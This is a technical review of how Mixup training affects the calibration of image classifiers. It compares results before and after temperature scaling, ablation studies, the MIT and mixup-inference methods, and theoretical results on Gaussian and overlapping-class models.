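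These results add only modest support to the claim about Mixup. With enough held-out images, histogram binning should bring any network's binned error close to zero, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably due as much to sampling as to the training method. Two Mixup results, 4.34 and 6.14 points, look like failures of the binning, because temperature scaling had brought the same networks' errors to 1.12 and 0.91 points.

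Neither method can correct errors that differ between groups of images with the same confidence. Suppose that half of the images with 90% confidence are daylight photographs, of which the network gets 98% right, and half are night photographs, of which it gets 82% right. No rule based on confidence alone can distinguish the two groups. ECE doesn't detect the errors either, because they cancel when the two groups are averaged.

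Results for other networks are less consistent. With DenseNet-121, Mixup raised recalibrated ECE in six of nine comparisons on the CIFAR sets and SVHN. With pretrained ResNets fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, it did so in five of six.

Wang and colleagues blame the soft labels, which penalise confidence during training. Consistent with this explanation, label smoothing of 0.1 raised ResNet-18's ECE after temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 from 2.56 to 3.38 points. But lowering confidence during training does not always make a network harder to calibrate afterwards. Focal loss also lowers confidence, by giving less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, yet it reduced the same ECE to as little as 1.04 points.

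### Log loss and the Brier score

A classifier can have low ECE without making useful predictions. One that gave every CIFAR-10 test image a 10% probability for each class would have an ECE of zero, because the classes are equally common. Log loss (the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class) and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label) both penalise such a classifier. Both are "proper" scores, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

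Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain how these scores relate to recalibration. For a classifier f, the expected score, or risk, splits into two parts:

$$\text{Risk}(f) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g\circ f)}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\min_g \text{Risk}(g\circ f)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Here g is any function that converts the network's probabilities into new ones. The calibration error is the part of the loss that the best g would remove. The refinement error is the part that remains, and it depends on how well the network's outputs separate the classes. Berta and colleagues estimate the refinement error by the log loss after temperature scaling. Because temperature scaling is only one kind of g, their estimate also includes any calibration error that temperature scaling cannot remove.

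By this measure, Mixup looks considerably better on some datasets. In the 2023 appendix, Mixup lowered the log loss after temperature scaling in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, log loss was lower or equal with Mixup in all 12. On SVHN, it was equal or higher every time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was mostly higher, and ResNet-110 and ResNet-152 also lost accuracy.

For ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100, Mixup with α = 1 raised recalibrated ECE from 2.42 to 3.52 points, the largest increase in the comparison, but cut log loss from 0.92 to 0.85. It also raised accuracy from 75.3% to 79.6%. The Mixup network is the better choice for someone who wants the best probabilities overall, even though its confidence is about a point further from its accuracy.

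"Less calibratable" therefore means only that a user who applies temperature scaling should not expect Mixup to improve calibration further, and may lose a few tenths of a point. Mixup networks can still be calibrated. Even that ResNet-152, at 3.52 points, was far better calibrated than the standard network before temperature scaling, at 11.7. The claim is irrelevant to a user with no held-out labelled images, who has to rely on raw confidence. At α = 0.1, Mixup had the better raw ECE in 14 of 16 comparisons.

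Regression, where a network predicts a quantity instead of a class, offers a partial parallel. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) combined several regularisation methods with recalibration after training. None significantly improved calibration beyond recalibration alone, and they tended to worsen log loss. Mixup was not the subject of that test, and mixup's log loss results on the CIFAR datasets are more favourable.

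### Repeats by other groups

Two later comparisons include recalibrated ECE for the same image sets. Each cell gives the standard network's score first and Mixup's second, in points.

| Study and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, ResNet-101 | 0.58 vs 1.47 | 1.82 vs 2.58 | 1.62 vs 1.93 |
| Luo and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.97 vs 1.37 | 2.93 vs 2.14 | 3.18 vs 1.92 |
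| Luo and colleagues, ResNet-101 | 0.92 vs 1.18 | 2.63 vs 3.69 | 3.50 vs 1.97 |

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) supports Wang and colleagues' finding on all three datasets. Its figures are averages of four runs, and the differences are larger than the standard deviations, which are at most 0.19 points. It also reproduces the reversal on the CIFAR datasets, where Mixup's ECE was lower before temperature scaling (2.20 points against 4.30 on CIFAR-10, and 5.77 against 14.33 on CIFAR-100).

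The other results are split, with Mixup ahead in three of six cases. Luo and colleagues took some of their figures from the *RankMixup* paper (Noh and colleagues, 2023), so not all of these are new experiments. Two of Mixup's three wins are on Tiny-ImageNet, where temperature scaling left the standard networks' ECEs unchanged at 3.18 and 3.50 points. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* reports that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a standard ResNet-101 of similar accuracy from 4.03 to 1.62. The two Tiny-ImageNet wins may therefore reflect how the temperature was chosen. AugMix, which keeps hard labels, had a lower recalibrated ECE than standard training in all six cases.

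*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* also reports raw scores for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where Mixup with α = 1 increased the ECE from 3.65 to 12.30 points but improved the Brier score (multiplied by 100) from 8.90 to 8.54. If calibration worsened, as the ECE suggests, refinement must have improved by more for the Brier score to fall.

There is less evidence on larger datasets. In the same paper, Mixup lowered ECE on ImageNet from 4.12 to 1.8 points for a ResNet-50 and from 9.03 to 5.81 for ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. Luo and colleagues report a drop from 9.10 to 7.07 for ResNet-50. Both sets of results include only ECE before temperature scaling, so they don't show whether Mixup would keep its advantage afterward.

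## Experiments that take Mixup apart

Mixup changes the images and the labels together, so you can't tell from a comparison with standard training which change affects confidence. Several groups have separated the effects of the two changes by training networks with only part of the method.

### Mixed images with hard labels

In 2019, Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether the blended images alone could explain the improvement in calibration they had found with Mixup, since a constant supply of new blends makes memorisation harder. They blended images as usual but gave each blend the hard label of the nearer class, so a picture that was 60% dog and 40% cat counted as 100% dog.

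Networks trained this way did not show the calibration benefit of full Mixup. Thulasidasan and colleagues concluded that the benefit depends largely on the soft labels. They measured raw ECE in this test, which matters for interpreting the result.

### Shrinkage plus noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, showed that Mixup is equivalent to standard training on altered data with random noise added. The distribution of λ is symmetric, so one can always call the image with the larger share A and let λ run from 0.5 to 1. Let λ̄ be the average of λ over that range, and let x̄ and ȳ be the mean image and mean label of the training set. Then

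$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + \bar\lambda\,(x_A - \bar{x}) + \varepsilon_x, \qquad \tilde{y} = \bar{y} + \bar\lambda\,(y_A - \bar{y}) + \varepsilon_y$$

$$\varepsilon_x = (\lambda-\bar\lambda)\,x_A + (1-\lambda)\,x_B - (1-\bar\lambda)\,\bar{x}$$

and ε_y has the same form with labels in place of images. Apart from the noise, each image and each label moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its mean. The noise terms average to zero over random draws of λ and of the partner image B. They are also correlated, because the same λ and the same partner produce both.

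The fraction λ̄ is the average larger label share given earlier, which is 0.75 at α = 1. With ten equally common classes, ȳ gives 0.1 to every class, so at α = 1 the shrunken label gives the true class 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775 and each other class 0.025. The true class gets more than 0.75 because one partner in ten comes from the same class. This label is exactly what label smoothing with a share of 0.25 produces. The equivalent share is 0.16 at α = 0.4 and 0.10 at α = 0.2.

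The noise is a particular blend's label minus this average. When a dog picture is labeled 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat, the noise is −0.175 on "dog", +0.375 on "cat" and −0.025 on each of the other eight classes.

Label smoothing alone doesn't explain Mixup's effect on confidence, however. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, Mixup at α = 0.4, with an equivalent share of 0.16, had a far lower raw ECE than label smoothing with a share of only 0.1. The likely reason is that Mixup pairs its soft labels with shrunken images. An ordinary test photograph lies further from the mean image than these do, so the network can be more confident about it than the average label would suggest.

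Carratino and colleagues made this into a correction at test time. They shrink the test image by the same λ̄ and then undo the label shrinkage on the network's output:

$$\text{prediction}(x) = \bar{y}\,\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{\bar\lambda}\Bigr) + \frac{1}{\bar\lambda}\, f\bigl(\bar\lambda x + (1-\bar\lambda)\,\bar{x}\bigr)$$

Here f gives the logits. With balanced classes, the first term adds the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output, so the formula amounts to temperature scaling with T = λ̄ on a shrunken image. Setting the temperature takes no held-out images, because α determines it. The formula is a heuristic, though, since the labels are probabilities and it rescales logits.

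For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at α = 0.5, the correction lowered ECE from 7.07 to 2.80 points. At α = 0.25, it raised ECE slightly, from 2.36 to 2.91. A temperature that depends only on α can't adjust for how overconfident or underconfident a particular network is. The same correction always worsened the calibration of networks with standard training.

### Four partial versions of Mixup

Wang and colleagues used the decomposition to look for the cause of Mixup's higher ECE after temperature scaling. They trained networks on four partial versions:

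- **Shrinkage only** uses the shrunken images and shrunken labels, without the noise.
- **Labels only** keeps the original image but mixes its label with that of a random partner.
- **Same-class mixing** blends two images of one class and keeps their one-hot label.
- **Images only** blends images from any classes but keeps the one-hot label of one of them, much like the 2019 test.

The table averages their results over the four ResNets trained from scratch. Each cell gives recalibrated ECE in points, then accuracy.

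| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76, 95.9% | 0.73, 94.7% | 2.51, 74.9% | 1.31, 47.8% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 1.12, 95.5% | 0.86, 96.2% | 2.61, 78.5% | 1.85, 46.4% |
| Shrinkage only | 1.31, 95.6% | 1.65, 93.7% | 4.75, 71.0% | 2.06, 36.0% |
| Labels only | 1.31, 95.9% | 1.52, 94.5% | 4.08, 76.4% | 1.68, 46.6% |
| Same-class mixing | 0.54, 95.1% | 0.62, 94.8% | 1.81, 73.8% | 1.59, 44.1% |
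| Images only | 0.59, 94.8% | 0.51, 95.3% | 1.97, 75.1% | 1.64, 44.7% |

The two versions with soft labels made the networks less confident and gave higher ECE than standard training on every dataset. The two with one-hot labels did not penalise confidence, and they gave lower ECE than standard training on SVHN and the CIFAR sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, both one-hot versions did worse than standard training, and images-only mixing did about as badly as labels-only mixing.

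The one-hot versions lose most of Mixup's accuracy gain. On CIFAR-100, Mixup raised accuracy by 3.6 points and images-only mixing raised it by 0.2, while same-class mixing lowered it by 1.1. A possible reason, suggested by Carratino and colleagues, is that noise in the images penalises a network whose output changes steeply around a training image, which helps it generalise. In a two-class problem, this penalty has a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so the weight falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Hard labels push p towards 1 and so nearly remove the penalty, which soft labels preserve.

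That derivation uses an approximation that is accurate only for small noise, and Mixup's noise is not small. But when Carratino and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, minus one unstable term, its training and test performance was close to Mixup's.

The shrinkage-only networks trained on images with reduced contrast. If Wang and colleagues then tested them on ordinary photographs, as seems likely, part of the lost accuracy comes from that mismatch, so the 12-point drop on Tiny-ImageNet is weak evidence about soft labels.

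Labels-only mixing is a cleaner test because it amounts to label smoothing. The usual classification loss is linear in the label, so averaging it over random partners gives the same loss as training on the average label. Consistent with this, labels-only mixing gave ResNet-18 a recalibrated ECE of 3.33 points on CIFAR-100, almost the same as label smoothing with a share of 0.1. In the appendix to the 2023 paper, label smoothing with a share of only 0.01 raised the same network's recalibrated ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.65 to 1.35.

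Full Mixup is much easier to recalibrate than labels-only mixing, with an ECE on CIFAR-100 of 2.61 points versus 4.08, although for a given α the labels are equally soft on average. I think this is because Mixup's images match their split labels. An image labelled part dog and part cat really does contain some of both, whereas labels-only mixing can give that label to a clear picture of a dog. Blending the images therefore seems to undo much of the harm that soft labels do to recalibration.

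The choice of pairs also affects calibration. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* trained ResNet-34 networks on the CIFAR datasets, mixing either only pairs closer together than the median distance in each batch or only the more distant pairs. Mixing similar images gave better calibration. A blend of two very different images is more likely to resemble neither class, which makes its label unreliable.

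### Why the two tests disagree

Images-only mixing did badly in 2019 and well in 2023 because the two studies measured different things. The 2019 study measured raw ECE. Training on hard labels left its networks overconfident, and soft labels would have reduced that overconfidence. The 2023 study measured ECE after temperature scaling, which removes general overconfidence from any network. Soft labels then add no benefit, and the result depends on the errors that a single temperature can't correct.

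The confidence penalty that Wang and colleagues blame might cause such errors because it gives clear and ambiguous training images the same target of 77.5%. A network that learns this target well differs less in its confidence on easy and hard images. Temperature scaling can't restore the differences lost in training, although it can enlarge those that remain.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) tested both methods on the CIFAR sets and SVHN and broke the results down by the amount of label noise. Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE of either Mixup or standard training, and standard training still did not match Mixup. Most of the changes to standard training were within one standard deviation, which is unusual given how much temperature scaling helped in the studies above. Noisy labels also justify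 some doubt about every image, so soft labels should do less harm. The result limits how far the 2023 ablations generalise, since they used ordinary labels.

### Recovering each image's own output

Wang and colleagues wanted to keep the blended images, for their accuracy, but train on one-hot labels. Their method, mixup inference in training (MIT), blends the same two images twice with different weights:

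$$\tilde{x}_1 = \lambda_1 x_A + (1-\lambda_1)\,x_B, \qquad \tilde{x}_2 = \lambda_2 x_A + (1-\lambda_2)\,x_B$$

If the network's outputs change linearly between the two images, as Mixup encourages, then the logits z̃₁ and z̃₂ of the blends are the same weighted averages of the logits z_A and z_B of the original images. That gives two linear equations in two unknowns, with the solution

$$z_A = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,\tilde{z}_1 - (1-\lambda_1)\,\tilde{z}_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad z_B = \frac{\lambda_1\tilde{z}_2 - \lambda_2\tilde{z}_1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

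(The paper prints the formula for z_B with the two blends swapped in the numerator.) The training loss then compares z_A with the one-hot label of A, and z_B with that of B. The network processes only mixed images during training, but it never has to match a soft label.

Suppose λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.3, and the network's "dog" logits for the two blends are 4.6 and 2.2. The dog picture's logit is then (0.7 × 4.6 − 0.1 × 2.2) / 0.6 = 5, and the cat picture's is (0.9 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 4.6) / 0.6 = 1. Mixing 5 and 1 in the original proportions gives back 4.6 and 2.2.

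Real networks are not exactly linear, and dividing by λ₁ − λ₂ magnifies the resulting error. If the first blend's logit is off by 0.1, the dog logit in this example is off by about 0.12. With λ₁ = 0.55 and λ₂ = 0.45, it would be off by 0.55. Wang and colleagues therefore draw λ₁ above 0.5 and λ₂ below it, and in their main versions also require the two to differ by more than 0.5.

One version solves the equations only at the last layer. Another also solves them after every block of the ResNet, then remixes the recovered features with new weights before passing them on. The table shows both versions with the minimum difference and α = 1, in the same format as before.

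| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76, 95.9% | 0.73, 94.7% | 2.51, 74.9% | 1.31, 47.8% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 1.12, 95.5% | 0.86, 96.2% | 2.61, 78.5% | 1.85, 46.4% |
| MIT, last layer | 0.56, 94.4% | 0.56, 95.8% | 2.26, 77.2% | 1.31, 46.9% |
| MIT, every block | 0.64, 96.3% | 0.69, 96.1% | 1.97, 78.3% | 1.37, 50.5% |

On the CIFAR sets, the every-block version matches Mixup's accuracy to within 0.2 points and has lower recalibrated ECE. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, where Mixup at α = 1 reduces accuracy, the every-block version improves on standard training. Its log loss after temperature scaling is also lower, averaging 0.78 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.88 for Mixup and 0.94 for standard training.

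The labels don't account for all of this. The every-block version also mixes internal features, as Manifold Mixup does. The last-layer version doesn't, and it is less accurate than the every-block version on all four datasets and 1.5 points less accurate than standard training on SVHN. It is the closer test of what one-hot labels do for Mixup. Its ECE is lower than Mixup's on every dataset, but it is less accurate than Mixup on three of them.

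Wang and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet results don't support their statement that all versions of MIT recalibrate better than standard training. Among networks trained from scratch, neither version has a clear advantage. With two pretrained networks included, the every-block version is 0.08 points ahead of standard training on average, and the last-layer version is 0.21 points behind. The every-block version's lead comes almost entirely from a pretrained ResNet-152, which went from 1.96 to 1.26 but lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

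MIT is less sensitive to α than Mixup. For α from 0.1 to 1.4, the every-block version (tested with ResNet-18 and ResNet-110) beat Mixup after temperature scaling, except with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. According to the appendix, however, its raw outputs are badly calibrated because nothing in training limits confidence. It is therefore unsuitable without held-out images to fit a temperature.

### Mixup inference at test time

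The same equations can improve a network already trained with Mixup. *Mixup Inference* (2019) proposed mixing each test image with sampled images as a defence against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Wang and colleagues added a step that solves for the test image's own logits. They blend the test image with a random image at two values of λ, solve the equations, repeat this 15 times with new partners and average the results. Setting λ₂ = 0 reduces the computation, because the second "blend" is then just the partner image, whose logits one can compute in advance.

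For networks trained at α = 1, this version, which needs less compute, cut the average recalibrated ECE on CIFAR-100 from 2.61 to 1.32 points and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points but increased ECE from 1.85 to 2.12. The full version, which needs two passes through the network per repetition, left ECE on Tiny-ImageNet almost unchanged at 1.83.

Mixup inference takes fifteen or more passes per image, which is a lot of compute that could instead be used to run a deep ensemble. Wang and colleagues compared the two with ResNet-110. Ensembles of independently trained Mixup networks were more accurate than mixup inference, and even ensembles of standard networks were about as accurate. Mixup inference had no consistent advantage in recalibrated ECE or log loss either. Its remaining advantage is that it requires training only one network instead of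 several.

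## What has been proved about Mixup and calibration

The mathematical results favour Mixup more than the recalibration experiments do. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that Mixup lowers ECE in a simple statistical model. (The lead author is not the Zhang who introduced Mixup.) *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* proves that temperature scaling can fail on data where a modified form of Mixup does well. Yet Wang and colleagues found that Mixup had the higher ECE in about 82% of comparisons after temperature scaling. Whether these results conflict depends on what the theorems assume and which error they concern.

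### Two classes and a linear classifier

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, each example x is a list of p numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The examples of each class form a round Gaussian cloud:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The two clouds have centres θ* and −θ* and the same known spread σ. The classifier has to estimate θ* from n training examples, which it does by averaging x·y:

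$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i$$

Multiplying by y flips the negative examples onto the positive side, so all n examples help to locate the same centre. The classifier predicts the sign of θ̂ᵀx and gives class +1 the probability

$$P(+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

This formula would be exact with θ* in place of θ̂, so all miscalibration in the model comes from errors in estimating θ*. The Mixup classifier averages x̃·ỹ over all pairs of training examples and over λ, then uses the same confidence formula.

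Zhang and colleagues proved three results about the ECE of these two classifiers. The results hold for large samples, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, and concern the true ECE rather than a binned estimate.

- When p is comparable to n (p/n lies in some range above zero) and θ* is not too long, there is a mixing distribution for which ECE(Mixup) < ECE(standard).
- When p/n is close enough to zero, ECE(standard) < ECE(Mixup) for every fixed mixing strength.
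- When θ* is long enough, a first small amount of mixing lowers ECE, and it does so faster the larger p/n is.

The first theorem guarantees that some mixing strength works, but not necessarily the one a user has chosen. The third describes only the slope at α = 0, so it doesn't imply that the total benefit at α = 1 grows with p/n.

### Mixup as a fixed temperature

The proof rests on a short calculation. Multiplying out x̃·ỹ and averaging over all pairs gives

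$$\hat\theta^{\,mix} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\bigr]\,\hat\theta \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(1-\lambda)\bigr]\,\bar{x}\,\bar{y}$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the training inputs and labels. With balanced classes, ȳ is close to zero and the last term nearly vanishes. For λ drawn from Beta(α, α), the remaining factor works out as

$$\hat\theta^{\,mix} \approx \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\hat\theta$$

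Mixup therefore shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. It multiplies the length by 0.86 at α = 0.2 and by 2/3 at α = 1, and the factor approaches 1/2 as α grows. At α = 1, a logit of 3 (95% confidence) becomes 2 (88% confidence), the same effect as dividing every logit by a temperature of 1.5. The predicted classes hardly change, so the theoretical model does not capture the accuracy gains that Mixup brings in practice.

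Shorter weights help because the standard classifier is overconfident. Its estimate θ̂ contains a small random error in each of the p coordinates. These errors add about σ²p/n to the squared length of θ̂, which inflates the logits without adding information about the class. With σ = 1, the logit that the evidence justifies is the classifier's logit multiplied by

$$\rho \approx \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{\|\theta^*\|^2 + p/n}$$

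Calibration is best when Mixup's factor equals ρ. The table applies these formulas to a point that the standard classifier labels with 95% confidence, with θ* of length 1.

| p/n | Correct confidence | Standard | Mixup, α = 1 | α that would calibrate exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.88 | none |

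When p/n is small, α = 1 overcorrects and makes the classifier underconfident, much as it did in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN sweeps. When p/n is 2, no α corrects enough, because Mixup can at most halve the weights. (The published proof treats any amount of shrinkage as available. The theorem survives, because a smaller amount still lowers ECE.)

A temperature fitted on held-out data would be close to 1/ρ and would calibrate the standard classifier almost perfectly at any p/n. Temperature scaling would also work for the Mixup classifier, whose logits differ from the standard classifier's only in scale. The theorem compares Mixup with an uncorrected classifier, and in the same model the two would be almost equally well calibrated after temperature scaling. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that Mixup may be most useful when data are scarce and people seldom recalibrate.

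The shrinkage also depends on the choice of classifier. Averaging x·y gives shorter weights under Mixup because Mixup shrinks both the inputs and the labels. Least-squares regression instead divides the average of x·y by the average of x·xᵀ. If the inputs and labels each average exactly zero, mixing shrinks both of these averages by the same factor, so least squares gives the same weights with and without Mixup. The factor (2α+1)/(α+1) therefore should not be read as the temperature that Mixup applies to a real network, where the shrunken images and shrunken labels can partly offset each other.

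### Extensions of the Gaussian result

Zhang and colleagues extended the theorem to test data whose class centres have moved from ±θ* to ±θ′. Some mixing strength still lowers ECE if

$$(\theta' - \theta^*)^\top \theta^* \le \frac{p}{2n}$$

They describe this shift as "not too large", but the condition restricts its direction more than its size. If the classes move closer together, the standard classifier becomes even more overconfident, and the condition holds however far they move. But if they move far enough apart, the classifier becomes underconfident, and shrinking its weights makes that worse.

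Another version covers data produced by passing a Gaussian variable through an arbitrary function, as some image generators do. The classifier must first learn to undo that function almost exactly. Mixup then blends the recovered variables instead of the raw inputs, which is closer to Manifold Mixup than to blending pixels.

The semi-supervised theorems concern pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier trained on labelled data assigns labels to unlabelled data and then trains on both. In the Gaussian model, pseudo-labelling lowers ECE when labelled data are scarce but raises it when they are plentiful. ECE rises because a point that noise has carried across the boundary gets the label of the side where it landed, so the noise no longer averages out and the classes appear further apart than they are. Adding Mixup in the last training step lowers ECE again if the mixing strength is suitable.

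Zhang and colleagues tested this with an 18-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, treating half of each training set as unlabelled. Pseudo-labelling alone improved calibration in two of the four runs they plot and worsened it in the other two. Adding Mixup at α = 1 improved calibration in all four.

They also proved the three main results for maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level. This extension adds little in the Gaussian model, because the standard classifier is overconfident at every level and a suitable shrinkage reduces all the gaps together.

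### Wider and deeper networks

To see whether neural networks follow the same pattern, Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with α = 1 throughout. They varied the width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer in networks with eight hidden layers, and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers at a fixed width. Mixup lowered ECE in the larger networks and sometimes raised it in the smallest. It also tended to lower test loss in the larger networks.

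This agrees with the theory only by analogy, because p in the Gaussian model is both the number of inputs and the number of weights, while widening a network adds weights but not inputs. It is unclear from the theorem which number to use for a network. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, p/n is 0.06 if p is the number of pixel values and over 200 if p is the number of weights in a ResNet-18.

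The experiments also compare only raw ECE. The vertical axes in Zhang and colleagues' plots reach 40 points for CIFAR-10 and 50 for CIFAR-100, so some of these networks were probably far more overconfident than the ResNets in the recalibration studies. A simpler explanation is that larger networks overfit more, so Mixup has more overconfidence to correct, and temperature scaling might have corrected it too.

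### When classes overlap

The other theorem describes miscalibration that a single temperature cannot fix. Suppose some pictures could equally well be dogs or wolves, so a calibrated network should give each class 50%. A network that has memorised its training images will give nearly 100% to "dog" for pictures close to a training image labelled "dog", and likewise for "wolf". Raising the temperature lowers the confidence in "dog", but it spreads the freed probability over "wolf", "lorry" and every other class alike.

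Chidambaram and Ge turn this into a theorem in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. They assume k roughly equally common classes, many of which overlap with a few others, and a training set that is much larger than k. They also make two assumptions about the network:

- On every training image, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all others by more than log k, and the other logits differ from one another only by an amount that does not grow with k.
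- The logit of the labelled class changes little in a small neighbourhood around many of the training images in the overlapping regions.

They measure error by the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true class probabilities and the predicted ones, which is the log loss minus the lowest log loss that any classifier could reach. They even let temperature scaling use the true probabilities to choose the best T. In their one-dimensional example, neighbouring classes occupy intervals of length 1, offset by a distance s, so s = 0 is complete overlap and s = 1 is none. Many networks satisfy the assumptions, and for each of them the error after temperature scaling is at least of order

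$$\Bigl(1 - s - \frac{1}{k}\Bigr)\log k$$

Temperature scaling's error grows with the overlap. It also grows with the number of classes, at the same rate as the error of random guessing, and in this sense the method becomes "asymptotically no better than random". The bound extends to higher dimensions.

The theorem puts no lower limit on ECE, as an example shows. Suppose there are 100 classes, and a network gives "dog" a logit of 15 and every other class 0 on a group of pictures. Half of the pictures are certainly dogs, and half are equally likely to be dogs or wolves, so "dog" is right 75% of the time. The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 2.6, which gives "dog" a probability of 75% and each other class 0.25%. The ECE is then zero because confidence equals accuracy, but the KL divergence is 1.4 because "wolf" gets far too little probability on the ambiguous half. Equal probabilities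 for all classes would give a KL divergence of 4.3, so a network can be much better than guessing even though both divergences grow like log k.

The assumption that the other logits are close together also matters. If a network gives "wolf" a clearly higher logit than "lorry" on an ambiguous picture, as many networks probably do, a higher temperature raises the probability of "wolf" first. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the paper reports a mean of 14.6 for the largest logit and 0.4 for the second largest. This supports the assumed gap between the largest logit and the rest, but not the assumption that the rest are close together.

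### The modified Mixup loss

Ordinary Mixup places its blends on the lines between pairs of images. In a space with many dimensions these lines fill no volume, so the loss leaves the predictions at almost every point unconstrained. Chidambaram and Ge therefore analyse "d-Mixup", which blends d + 1 images at once, where d is the number of input dimensions:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{d+1}\lambda_j x_j, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{j=1}^{d+1} \lambda_j \log P(y_j \mid z)$$

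The weights λ₁, …, λ_{d+1} are random and add up to 1, with every combination equally likely. The images in a blend must lie within a fixed distance of one another and differ in sufficiently separate directions. At each point, a network that minimises this loss gives each class a probability proportional to the weight that the class contributes to the blends there. Where dogs and wolves overlap, both contribute substantially, so both get substantial probability.

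Under further conditions, the KL divergence of such a network stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of classes or the overlap. These conditions require that classes that don't overlap lie far apart. The blends must cover almost all of the space where real examples occur and include enough of each overlapping class. The network must also avoid extreme confidence at the few points that no blend reaches. Even then, the KL divergence may be well above zero. The constant is unspecified and may be no smaller than log k, which is only 2.3 for 10 classes and 4.6 for 100.

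For CIFAR images, d is 3,072, so each training example would blend 3,073 images. The paper acknowledges that this is impractical and conjectures that pairs are enough for real neural networks. In one dimension, the theorem covers pairs if only nearby points are mixed, but ordinary Mixup pairs images at random, usually from unrelated classes. The closest practical method is probably the one in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, which restricts mixing to similar images and improved calibration.

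### Experiments with overlapping classes

The supporting experiments use ordinary Mixup and versions that mix three or five points. Chidambaram and Ge trained ResNeXt-50 networks on two Gaussian classes in 300 dimensions, at three distances between the classes. As the classes move closer together and overlap more, the best possible accuracy falls from about 98% to 67% and then 53%.

| Best possible accuracy | ECE, standard after temperature scaling | ECE, Mixup | ECE, five-point mixing |
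|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4.1 points | 11.6 points | 19.8 points |
| 67% | 40.5 points | 14.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 53% | 46.9 points | 19.5 points | 10.2 points |

Mixing did worse when the classes barely overlapped and much better when they overlapped heavily, as the theory predicts. The paper then created overlap in image datasets by pairing classes and switching 0%, 25% or 50% of the training labels to the partner class. The table gives log loss on the test images at each noise level, next to the log loss from giving every class the same probability (log k).

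| Dataset | Standard after temperature scaling | Mixup | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.01, 3.21, 5.95 | 0.82, 1.31, 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.50, 6.38, 8.02 | 2.46, 2.98, 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 0.69, 1.68, 4.18 | 0.34, 0.85, 1.50 | 2.30 |

The last column casts doubt on these experiments. A very large temperature makes all the probabilities equal, so a well-fitted temperature should never leave the log loss much above log k. The reported value is well above log k in six of the nine cases, and so are the standard network's losses on the two heavily overlapping Gaussian datasets (3.73 and 4.30, where equal probabilities give 0.69).

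Temperature scaling also lowered the standard network's log loss by about 9% in all nine image comparisons, whatever the dataset or noise level. When nearly all confidences are close to 100%, log loss is roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the temperature, so this pattern suggests that T was about 1.1 in each comparison. The fitting procedure probably stopped too early. The paper's explanation, that the large temperature needed to reduce ECE would not be optimal for log loss, is hard to reconcile with losses this high.

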